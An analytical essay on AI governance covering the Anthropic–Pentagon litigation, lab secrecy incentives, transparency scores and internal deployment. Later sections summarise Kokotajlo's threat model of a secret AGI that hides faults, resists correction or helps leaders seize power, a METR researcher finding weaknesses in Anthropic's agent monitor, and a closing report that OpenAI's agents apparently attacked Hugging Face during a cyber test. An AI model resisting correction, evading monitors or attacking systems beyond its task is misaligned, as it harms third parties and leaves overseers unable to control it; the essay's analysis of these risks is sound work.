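Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the federal ban and one of the two designations on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The statute before her defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary.

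The government's technical case was weak by then. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, this left only "trust" as a reason specific to Anthropic.

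The other lawsuit went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges to designations under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation, two to one.

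The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how the appeals court could do this without contradicting Lin about Anthropic's motives. The majority read the Supply Chain Security Act as covering any serious risk, even if the supplier means no harm. It then asked only whether Hegseth's worry was reasonable. Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had reportedly objected to a possible operation, so the majority accepted that a refusal in combat might lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought this statute also required malicious intent.

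The evidence about refusals looks weaker in Lin's account. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. The objection to an operation may be the executive's remark that Amodei had already disowned. Two incidents are limited evidence of what a military version would do in battle, though a court that asks only whether a minister's fear was reasonable doesn't need much more.

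On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

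For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, and by September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other suppliers. Civilian agencies, however, have moved towards Anthropic. Business Today reported that Anthropic agreed on 27 October to give federal, state and local bodies a 40 per cent discount.

Michael repeated on television in November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those bans would be much broader than the two limits in the California record.

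### What a military customer does to safety

A military customer can make a developer more careful. Government investigators vetted Anthropic for 18 months before they cleared it for top-secret work. Whenever Anthropic supplies a new model, the Pentagon and the cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those from people and other models. Few ordinary customers could insist on such checks. Commanders also have strong reasons to want a model that doesn't invent targets or leak plans.

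The same customer may want a model that rarely refuses. Biddle sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. Biddle had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the file was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but we can't tell from it whether OpenAI agreed to the request.

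Fewer refusals don't always make a model less safe. Developers train public models to refuse some requests because they can't tell who is asking, but a military analyst taking apart malware may need an answer that a stranger shouldn't get. The trouble comes from treating the refusal rate as a target. A developer can lower it by teaching the model to recognise legitimate requests, but it is easier to teach the model to comply with almost everything, and then it would also help a reckless officer or a spy with a stolen password.

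Military secrecy also makes it harder for the developer to notice mistakes. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes interrupt it. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. If Claude Gov gave bad advice on a classified network, Anthropic would learn of it only if the customer reported it, so Anthropic would have to find most of the model's faults before delivery.

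Punishing one company can also change how others behave. In October, 17 former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may get it blacklisted. The officials had served under both parties and included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Their fear is plausible, but the clearest test so far partly contradicts it.

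OpenAI provides that test. On 8 July 2026, four months after the designation, it published principles for its national security work. It said that its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the list. OpenAI claims nearly the same limits that Anthropic refused to drop, plus one more, yet the Pentagon uses ChatGPT and has banned Claude.

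OpenAI's contract may leave more judgement to the military, for example about what counts as directing a weapon. Amodei believed something similar and called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he wrote it hours after Anthropic lost the business to OpenAI. Or the Pentagon may have objected more to Anthropic's public criticism than to its terms, as Lin concluded. Without the full contracts, outsiders can't tell how much safety OpenAI's limits add, but OpenAI still seems to have thought it worthwhile to say publicly that it had limits.

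### The gap in European law

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, claims that the dispute could not take the same form in Europe. The European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law in force anywhere, would not prevent it. Article 2 exempts AI systems that suppliers sell or armies use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", and the exemption covers companies as well as ministries. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so a European defence ministry that wanted a model with minimal refusals would break no rule in the Act.

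The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells one system to both banks and an army, the Act applies to the civilian use, and a military system comes under the Act as soon as someone uses it for ordinary policing. Frontier laboratories earn nearly all their money from civilians, so the Act covers most of their work, but it would not cover a version built only for an army, like Claude Gov.

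### State money and military access in China

In China, outsiders find it harder to tell investment, purchase and compulsion apart. The state invests largely through guidance funds. A national or local government puts in public money, invites state companies, banks and private investors to add theirs, and hires managers to invest the total in industries that official plans favour. The largest fund for computer chips opened its third phase in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. It then helped set up an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan in early 2025. Such figures are often targets or pledges, and many local funds have raised much less than they announced, so adding up the announced amounts would exaggerate what AI companies receive.

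The companies also differ in their funding. Zhipu, a leading developer, took money from funds belonging to several Chinese cities. In January 2025 the US government put it on a trade blacklist, alleging that it had helped modernise the Chinese military, which Zhipu disputed. DeepSeek, by contrast, grew using profits from its founder's hedge fund. Many cities invest for jobs and tax revenue, so a city government's stake doesn't make a company a defence-funded laboratory.

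Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing technology, staff and facilities between the armed forces and the civilian economy. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University, examined 343 contracts for AI equipment that Chinese military units and state defence companies had published in 2020. Most of the suppliers it identified were private technology companies founded after 2010. The Chinese military, too, seemed to be buying from companies, though the most sensitive contracts were probably never published. The military may also draw on American work. C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, reported in July 2026 that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence.

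The Chinese government can compel companies more freely than the US government can. A 2017 law requires every organisation to assist state intelligence work, and no Chinese company has fought a military demand in open court as Anthropic did. The absence of such cases could mean that the government rarely makes these demands or that companies quietly comply, and published documents are not enough to tell which.

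### What could still be secret

Either country could have a classified programme to build a frontier model, since parts of defence budgets are secret. Some writers want governments to take over frontier development in a single project, which might well begin in secret.

The American evidence makes it less likely that the military has a secret lead. Pentagon officials spent three months arguing over access to a commercial model, and the military reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks failed. The National Security Agency, which would be an obvious home for a secret programme, adopted Mythos within weeks of its announcement. They would have had little reason to do this if they had something better, unless it was so secret that the officials who buy AI for the armed forces didn't know about it. No comparable dispute has revealed what the Chinese military uses, so even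 this indirect evidence is missing for China.

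## Why laboratories keep research results secret

A company can keep its research secret without a government order. When a laboratory finds a better way to train a model, it can publish the method, patent it or keep it as a trade secret.

Patents often protect training methods poorly, which gives laboratories a reason to keep those methods secret. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from the application, but the owner has to explain publicly how the invention works. A drug company can check for copying by buying a rival's pill and analysing it. Copying a training method is harder to detect, because a rival could read the patent, use the method in its own data centre and sell a model that shows no obvious sign of it. American courts also reject patents on abstract ideas, which makes many mathematical methods hard to protect. Google's researchers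 described the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in a 2017 paper. Google holds a patent on it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and many others have built their products on that design.

A trade secret needs no application and never expires. The law punishes people who steal it, but a rival can legally work out the same method independently. California, home to most American frontier laboratories, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A researcher can therefore take years of experience to a rival without copying any files.

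### Reasons to withhold

Profit is the most obvious reason. A method that halves the cost of training is worth most while competitors still pay the full price.

Governments may withhold research for reasons of national security, and they sometimes make others withhold it. Under a 1951 law, the US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. A company may also withhold details voluntarily because it fears that a foreign army would use them.

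OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019 because it worried that people would use the model to produce spam and false news. It released the full version that November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

A laboratory may also want to avoid scrutiny. Listing the books in its training data, for example, helps their authors sue. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

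Outsiders often can't tell these motives apart. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023 omitted the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". But fear of misuse can't explain everything companies hide. Wan and colleagues found that the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Nobody could do much harm by knowing how much electricity a model uses, but a competitor might use the figure to estimate the training compute, and an environmental group might use it to criticise the company.

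### What publishing brings

Researchers build their careers on published work, so a laboratory that forbids publication may lose them to one that allows it. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, thought this pressure was strong enough to keep AI research very open. She considered this dangerous because a great many people might then be able to build unsafe AGI before anyone could build a safe version.

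A good paper also impresses customers and investors, and it lets outsiders find mistakes for free. Publishing a method can also protect the laboratory's own use of it, since nobody else can normally patent something already public. Recruitment is probably a weaker reason to publish than it was in 2020, because the richest companies can now pay researchers enough to make up for a few unpublished papers.

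### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new method is worth *v* dollars a month to a laboratory while its rivals lack it. If the laboratory keeps the method secret, rivals will discover it or hear about it after *Ts* months. If the laboratory publishes, they need *Tp* months to put it to use. Secrecy is then worth *v* × *Ts*. Publishing is worth *v* × *Tp* plus *B*, the value of the recruits, reputation and outside checking that the paper brings. The laboratory gains by publishing if

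*B* > *v*(*Ts* − *Tp*)

Suppose a lead over competitors is worth $50 million a month to a laboratory, and lasts six months if the laboratory keeps a result secret but only two if it publishes. Publishing would shorten the lead by four months and so cost the laboratory $200 million. To be worthwhile, publishing would have to bring benefits worth more than that, which is a lot to expect from one paper.

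Rising revenue makes secrecy more attractive if it makes the method more valuable. If *v* doubles, *B* must exceed $400 million for publishing to be worthwhile. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 15 times its average quarterly revenue in 2025. If *v* rose in proportion, it would be about $740 million a month, and *B* would have to exceed nearly $3 billion. *B* may grow too, since a good recruit is worth more to a bigger company. But a method that cuts computing costs by a tenth saves more as the computing bill grows, while a paper about it probably attracts roughly the same number of recruits.

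Frequent leaks reduce the benefit of secrecy. If rivals would learn the secret after three months anyway, publishing shortens the laboratory's lead by only one month, and *B* need only exceed $50 million. If they would learn it within two months, secrecy gains nothing, and any benefit from publishing is enough to justify it. A laboratory can also respond to leaks by improving its security. Each extra month of secrecy is worth $50 million here, so it would pay up to that much for each month that better security adds. Leaks can therefore make a laboratory more open or more guarded, depending on how well security works. In 2020 Bergal doubted that large AI organisations could protect software from determined and well-funded thieves.

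The laboratory can also delay publication. If it waits four months, rivals can use the method after six months, which is when they would have had it anyway. The laboratory keeps its full lead and still gets most of *B*, unless someone else publishes the method first.

This calculation counts only what the laboratory gains. Other researchers may benefit from a published method, so laboratories will withhold some work that would have done the world good. They may also publish too much, because the calculation leaves out the harm other people could do with the method.

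### Two military secrets

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key first. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in 1970 that this step was unnecessary. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ classified their work on what became known as public-key cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published essentially the same method as Williamson's, and in 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced one that closely matched Cocks's. GCHQ disclosed its discoveries only in December 1997.

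GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret for 24 years, but it had the method to itself for less than four. Staying silent after that brought little advantage, and the Americans got the credit. The case also shows that published work can be an unreliable guide to who is ahead. In 1975, someone who had read every public paper on codes would have concluded that nobody had solved the problem.

Physicists working on nuclear fission tried to keep their results secret before any government required it. After German chemists published evidence of fission in January 1939, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and he asked colleagues in several countries to withhold findings about a possible chain reaction. The plan failed because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Its papers that spring showed that a splitting uranium nucleus releases extra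 neutrons, which could split further nuclei. Within weeks, German scientists were writing to their government about nuclear explosives.

In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so its authors could still claim priority later, and the *Physical Review* printed several of the withheld papers in 1946. This kept the findings from ordinary readers for up to six years while preserving some of the reputation that publishing brings. It couldn't stop spies, who passed far more valuable secrets to Moscow. The silence also aroused suspicion in the Soviet Union, where the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that leading Americans had stopped publishing on fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

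AI has no equivalent of Breit's committee. Laboratories in rival countries work on similar problems, and any of them can publish, so a training method is unlikely to stay exclusive to one laboratory for as long as Cocks's encryption method did.

### What laboratories disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, from training data to effects on the economy. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame covered it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

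The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues changed many of the questions for 2025 and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which scored 26, 32 and 14. Without those three, the 2025 average would be about 46, so they account for roughly five points of the 17-point fall. Some companies also stopped preparing their own reports for the index. Those reports had supplied much of the new information in 2024. For Anthropic, Mistral and four other companies, the researchers had to search for public information themselves.

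Among companies that the index scored in both years, Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five, Google six, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37. The new questions may explain the small drops, but they don't explain well why Meta lost half its score while Amazon's barely changed. IBM scored 95, so a company can answer nearly all the index's questions and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may ask their suppliers more questions than people using a chatbot at home do.

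Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and only four with open-source training code, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the size of their most expensive models and how much data they used to train them. Researchers can still estimate training compute from hardware and other clues, but without the code and data they can't repeat the work to check a claim.

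Google DeepMind had long been one of the field's most prolific publishers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that the laboratory had tightened its rules. Researchers had to convince more colleagues before they could publish a paper, and papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months. The company said its revised policies still allowed its teams to publish. A delay like this fits the worked example well, since a rival may already have the method after six months.

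### Developers that give their models away

Open-weight releases are the strongest evidence against the claim that companies always gain from secrecy. Other companies can adapt an open-weight model and offer it to customers, subject to its licence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate of four months, based on a broader index of capabilities. Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which suggests that closed laboratories hold a longer lead in some fields.

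If rivals typically needed 4.4 months to discover a secret, *B* in the worked example would only have to exceed $120 million. That is a rough guide at best, because the 4.4 months is a lag between whole models. A follower might match a leader's results with a different method while the leader's method stays secret.

A developer that is behind also loses less by publishing. Suppose it sells a tenth as much as the leader, so a new method is worth $5 million a month to it instead of $50 million. Publishing is then profitable if it brings in more than $20 million, and a popular free model may attract recruits and customers worth that much. This could explain why many Chinese developers release weights while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed. It also suggests that some of those Chinese developers would become more secretive if they took the lead.

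Even these developers withhold much of the information about how they built their models. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Rivals can study a downloaded model, but it doesn't show them which data the developer chose or which experiments failed. A few public and nonprofit projects release more. A Swiss consortium, for example, released the weights, data and training code of a model it trained on public supercomputers.

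### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI does not keep all its discoveries secret. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model that the public could not use. They covered 372 groups of results and claimed to solve, or make progress on, hundreds of open problems. OpenAI had announced a smaller set that August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

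OpenAI shared the papers, along with ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing it had used. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that it withheld the prompts and the model's name. An independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The prompts would have been easy to share, because nearly every result came from one AI agent responding to a single prompt, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reported.

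OpenAI's choice fits the worked example. A proof does almost nothing to help Google train a better model, so OpenAI loses very little by publishing it. The benefit could be large for a company preparing to sell shares. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that the manuscripts might make investors think OpenAI is close to AGI, or draw attention away from a dispute over its earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

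The manuscripts also show the value of outside checking. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error, while OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. In late November, only about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

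Proofs still need human readers after a computer has checked them. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes didn't match the accompanying paper. OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, but his team could find the mismatch only because it had both documents.

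Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant. Without the failures, outsiders can't work out how often the model succeeds or which kinds of problem it tends to fail on.

OpenAI was more secretive later that month. On 26 October it announced three more results but released the model's work on only two. It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). That caution is reasonable after the earlier withdrawals, but OpenAI had already announced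 that its model had succeeded, so it could benefit from the claim for months before anyone outside the committee could test it.

### Whether laboratories also withhold safety findings

Methods that make a model safer often give a laboratory less commercial advantage than methods that make it cheaper or more capable. Publishing safety methods may also reassure customers and regulators. By the reasoning in the worked example, laboratories should therefore share them more readily than training methods.

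The transparency index partly supports this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the percentage of questions on each topic that a company answered adequately. The mitigations in this table are measures that a developer takes to make the model itself less harmful:

| Model and developer | Compute | Capabilities | Risks | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 0 | 25 | 60 | 80 |
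| o3 (OpenAI) | 0 | 25 | 60 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 11 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 44 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 22 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 11 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed much more about risks and mitigations than about compute. DeepSeek and Meta, which let people download these models, did the reverse. Small differences in score mean little, because each topic has only a handful of questions and one answer can change a score by 20 points or more. xAI's zeros for risks and mitigations are harder to dismiss, because it also published little on other topics.

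These scores measure whether a company described its risks and safety tests in enough detail to satisfy the index. They can't be used to tell whether it hid a bad result. Wan and colleagues found that companies often describe their tests too vaguely for others to repeat them, and that only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model may therefore do well on a safety test partly because its training data included the answers.

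Stanford HAI also found that nearly all leading developers report results on standard tests of capability, but few report results on standard tests of qualities such as safety and fairness. A company could therefore describe its safety measures at length and still omit the test results customers need to compare it with a rival.

A company has more reason to hide unwelcome safety findings about its own product than to hide new safety methods. Publishing a new way to train models to refuse dangerous requests can make a laboratory look responsible, while publishing evidence that its model is easier to fool than a competitor's may reduce its sales. The Financial Times, citing people it didn't name, reported that Google DeepMind was especially reluctant to release papers that made Gemini look worse than other models.

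Some safety methods are also commercially valuable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They wanted systems to pursue goals that programmers found hard to specify. The method later helped turn language models into useful assistants, including ChatGPT. A laboratory that discovered a similar method today would have a strong commercial reason to keep it secret, even if it made models safer.

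Secrecy can also protect users for a time. If a researcher finds a phrase that switches off a model's safeguards, publishing it at once would help attackers before the developer could fix the flaw. To keep companies from hiding flaws forever, computer security researchers commonly set a deadline, often 90 days, and publish after that whether or not the company has fixed the flaw.

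## Powerful models in use before the public knows of them

A laboratory can also use a whole model in its own work, often before the public can use it, which is called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reserves the term for models that nobody outside the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes released models that do sensitive jobs inside the laboratory, such as writing training code or testing other models for safety. The wider definition makes sense for those jobs, because a model that puts a flaw into its successor's training does the same harm whether or not customers can use it.

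Companies often restrict internal models less than public ones. Employees may let a model read the company's private code, change experimental software and start training runs, as Kwon and Casper describe. They may also use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. Such versions are useful in safety work. For example, Anthropic used one to test how much Mythos Preview helped people with virology, because refusals would have hidden the model's capabilities. But a helpful-only model is also more useful to a malicious employee.

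### Why a developer might wait

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, according to Charnock and colleagues. The figure is self-reported, and a researcher who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. Even a much smaller boost would make a model worth having before anyone else does. Keeping the model in-house also leaves more chips for experiments, because none are needed to run it for customers.

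Release also lets rivals learn from the model through distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors.

Finally, releasing a model brings legal duties and public reaction. A California developer has to publish a report when it offers a new frontier model to others, but not when its own staff start using one. A company that expects bad press or a new law may prefer to say nothing about a new model for a while.

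The main reason to release a model promptly is money. OpenAI and Anthropic need growing sales to pay for their computing, and a model used only internally earns nothing directly. Delaney and colleagues observe that the period of internal-only use has shortened since GPT-4, as one would expect if competition for customers forces earlier releases. The incentive would reverse if using a model for research became worth more than selling access to it. The incentive to release is also weaker for a company such as Safe Superintelligence, whose investors have agreed to fund research without a product to sell.

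### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objected to such secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). It defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo guessed that frontier capabilities typically existed for three to nine months before their announcement. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to extend that delay while they used the system to build stronger ones, because they would fear that disclosure would bring a public backlash, a government shutdown, and faster racing by rivals. He compared them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

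Kokotajlo's safety argument starts with how few people would check the system. Perhaps a few dozen staff would have to judge whether it was trustworthy, and a handful of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. Engineers can take their time finding and fixing most faults in an AI system, but some faults could lead the system to hide the problem or resist correction. Kokotajlo thinks a single fault of that kind could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than its makers and has wide access to their computers. He expects a hurried, largely automated project to produce several such faults.

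Kokotajlo also objects to the secrecy on ethical grounds, even if the system does exactly what its makers want. The few people who control it could use it to take over a government. They might also begin with something smaller. For example, he imagines leaders who worry about standing trial for their earlier recklessness and ask their AI how to avoid it.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was more dangerous than secrecy because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that Chinese spies would learn about the models even if the American public didn't. He now wants developers to announce what their best internal systems can do, publish their argument that those systems are safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. He still doesn't want them to publish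 the models' weights.

That last proposal would be hard to carry out securely, since any of the 10,000 could copy the model's answers or pass on what they learned. A smaller number of outsiders may provide much of the benefit. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was given good access and spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that he found several vulnerabilities new to the company.

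Kokotajlo's argument also depends on AGI being easy to hide. He acknowledges that a system that had to learn from millions of customers would be hard to hide. A company that depends on sales would also have to explain to investors why its products had stopped improving while its computing bill kept growing.

### How far ahead the private models are

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in March 2023, which fits the middle of Kokotajlo's range. The gap between internal use and release looks shorter for more recent models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, reports that METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release, though OpenAI's staff probably had it for longer. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced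 it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, the broadest measurement, covered February and March 2026 and estimated that the most capable internal models were about two months ahead of the most capable public ones on average. Pistillo (2025) quotes the estimate in a 2026 revision of the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. The figure is below the low end of Kokotajlo's range, but he was estimating something slightly different, the time until a company announces a capability, while METR compared private models with public ones. His prediction that companies will hide AGI for longer is untested because nobody has yet announced a system that meets his definition.

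Faster AI progress can also widen the gap in ability between a laboratory's internal models and public ones, even if no company becomes more secretive. Suppose that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. Internal models two months ahead can then complete tasks about 1.4 times as long as public models can. If AI speeds up research so much that the doubling takes two months, the same two-month lead lets them complete tasks twice as long.

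A shorter gap is not always safer, either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most safety evaluations, so a company that released a model the day it finished training would have no time to test it. But staff don't usually wait for the tests before using a model. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of giving employees unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, which more and more of them used. A company can therefore be relying on a model in the same weeks it is testing it. It could keep that testing time and still tell the public that the model exists.

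### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it announced the model and published a 244-page description of its abilities and risks, but did not put it on sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never published such a document without offering the model commercially. Anthropic gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners.

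Anthropic said it restricted access to Claude Mythos because of the model's skill with software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare. A head start helps defenders a good deal because they have to repair a flaw in every copy of a program, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired copy.

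In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join the first 50 or so with access to Mythos Preview, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview and 15 weeks after its staff first had that model.

Fable 5 gave the public only some of what the partners had. According to mythos.one's unofficial guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the updated versions released on 1 September, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are the same model, but Fable refuses high-risk cyber and life-science requests or passes them to an older Claude model. Mythos Preview was still available only to Glasswing partners. The public therefore waited about two months for the model's general abilities and still did not have its most dangerous ones.

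### Protecting the public or keeping a lead

Anthropic acted as a company would if it wanted to protect the public from a dangerous model. It gave Mythos Preview to defenders, warned everyone else, and released the harmless parts when it could. It also gave the model to Google, a direct competitor, which a company guarding a technical lead would be unlikely to do.

Yet Anthropic's own researchers kept using the model while most of their competitors could not. If it really made them several times as productive, the restriction gave Anthropic a research advantage as well as giving defenders a head start. Concern for security best explains the choice of partners, but that leaves open how much the research advantage affected the decision to wait nine weeks instead of, say, five.

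Outsiders often can't tell from the timing of a release, either, whether a company withheld its model out of caution or self-interest. Once a rival sells an equally capable model, withholding no longer protects anyone, because attackers can use the rival's. The company's advantage disappears at the same time, so a cautious company and a self-interested one would both have reason to release then.

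Outsiders could judge better if they knew how a company used its model before releasing it. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what share of their internal computing goes to internally deployed models, which tasks those models perform, and how long they work without human direction. A sudden shift of computing towards an unreleased model would suggest that the company was using it to get ahead. Even companies with nothing to hide have a reason to keep these figures private, because disclosure would reveal their research plans and might provoke rivals into automating their own work faster. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing summaries and sharing the details with regulators or auditors who promise confidentiality.

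### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and data for other developers, disclosed that someone had attacked it. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their cyber abilities, and moved to contain them. OpenAI published its account on 26 August in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

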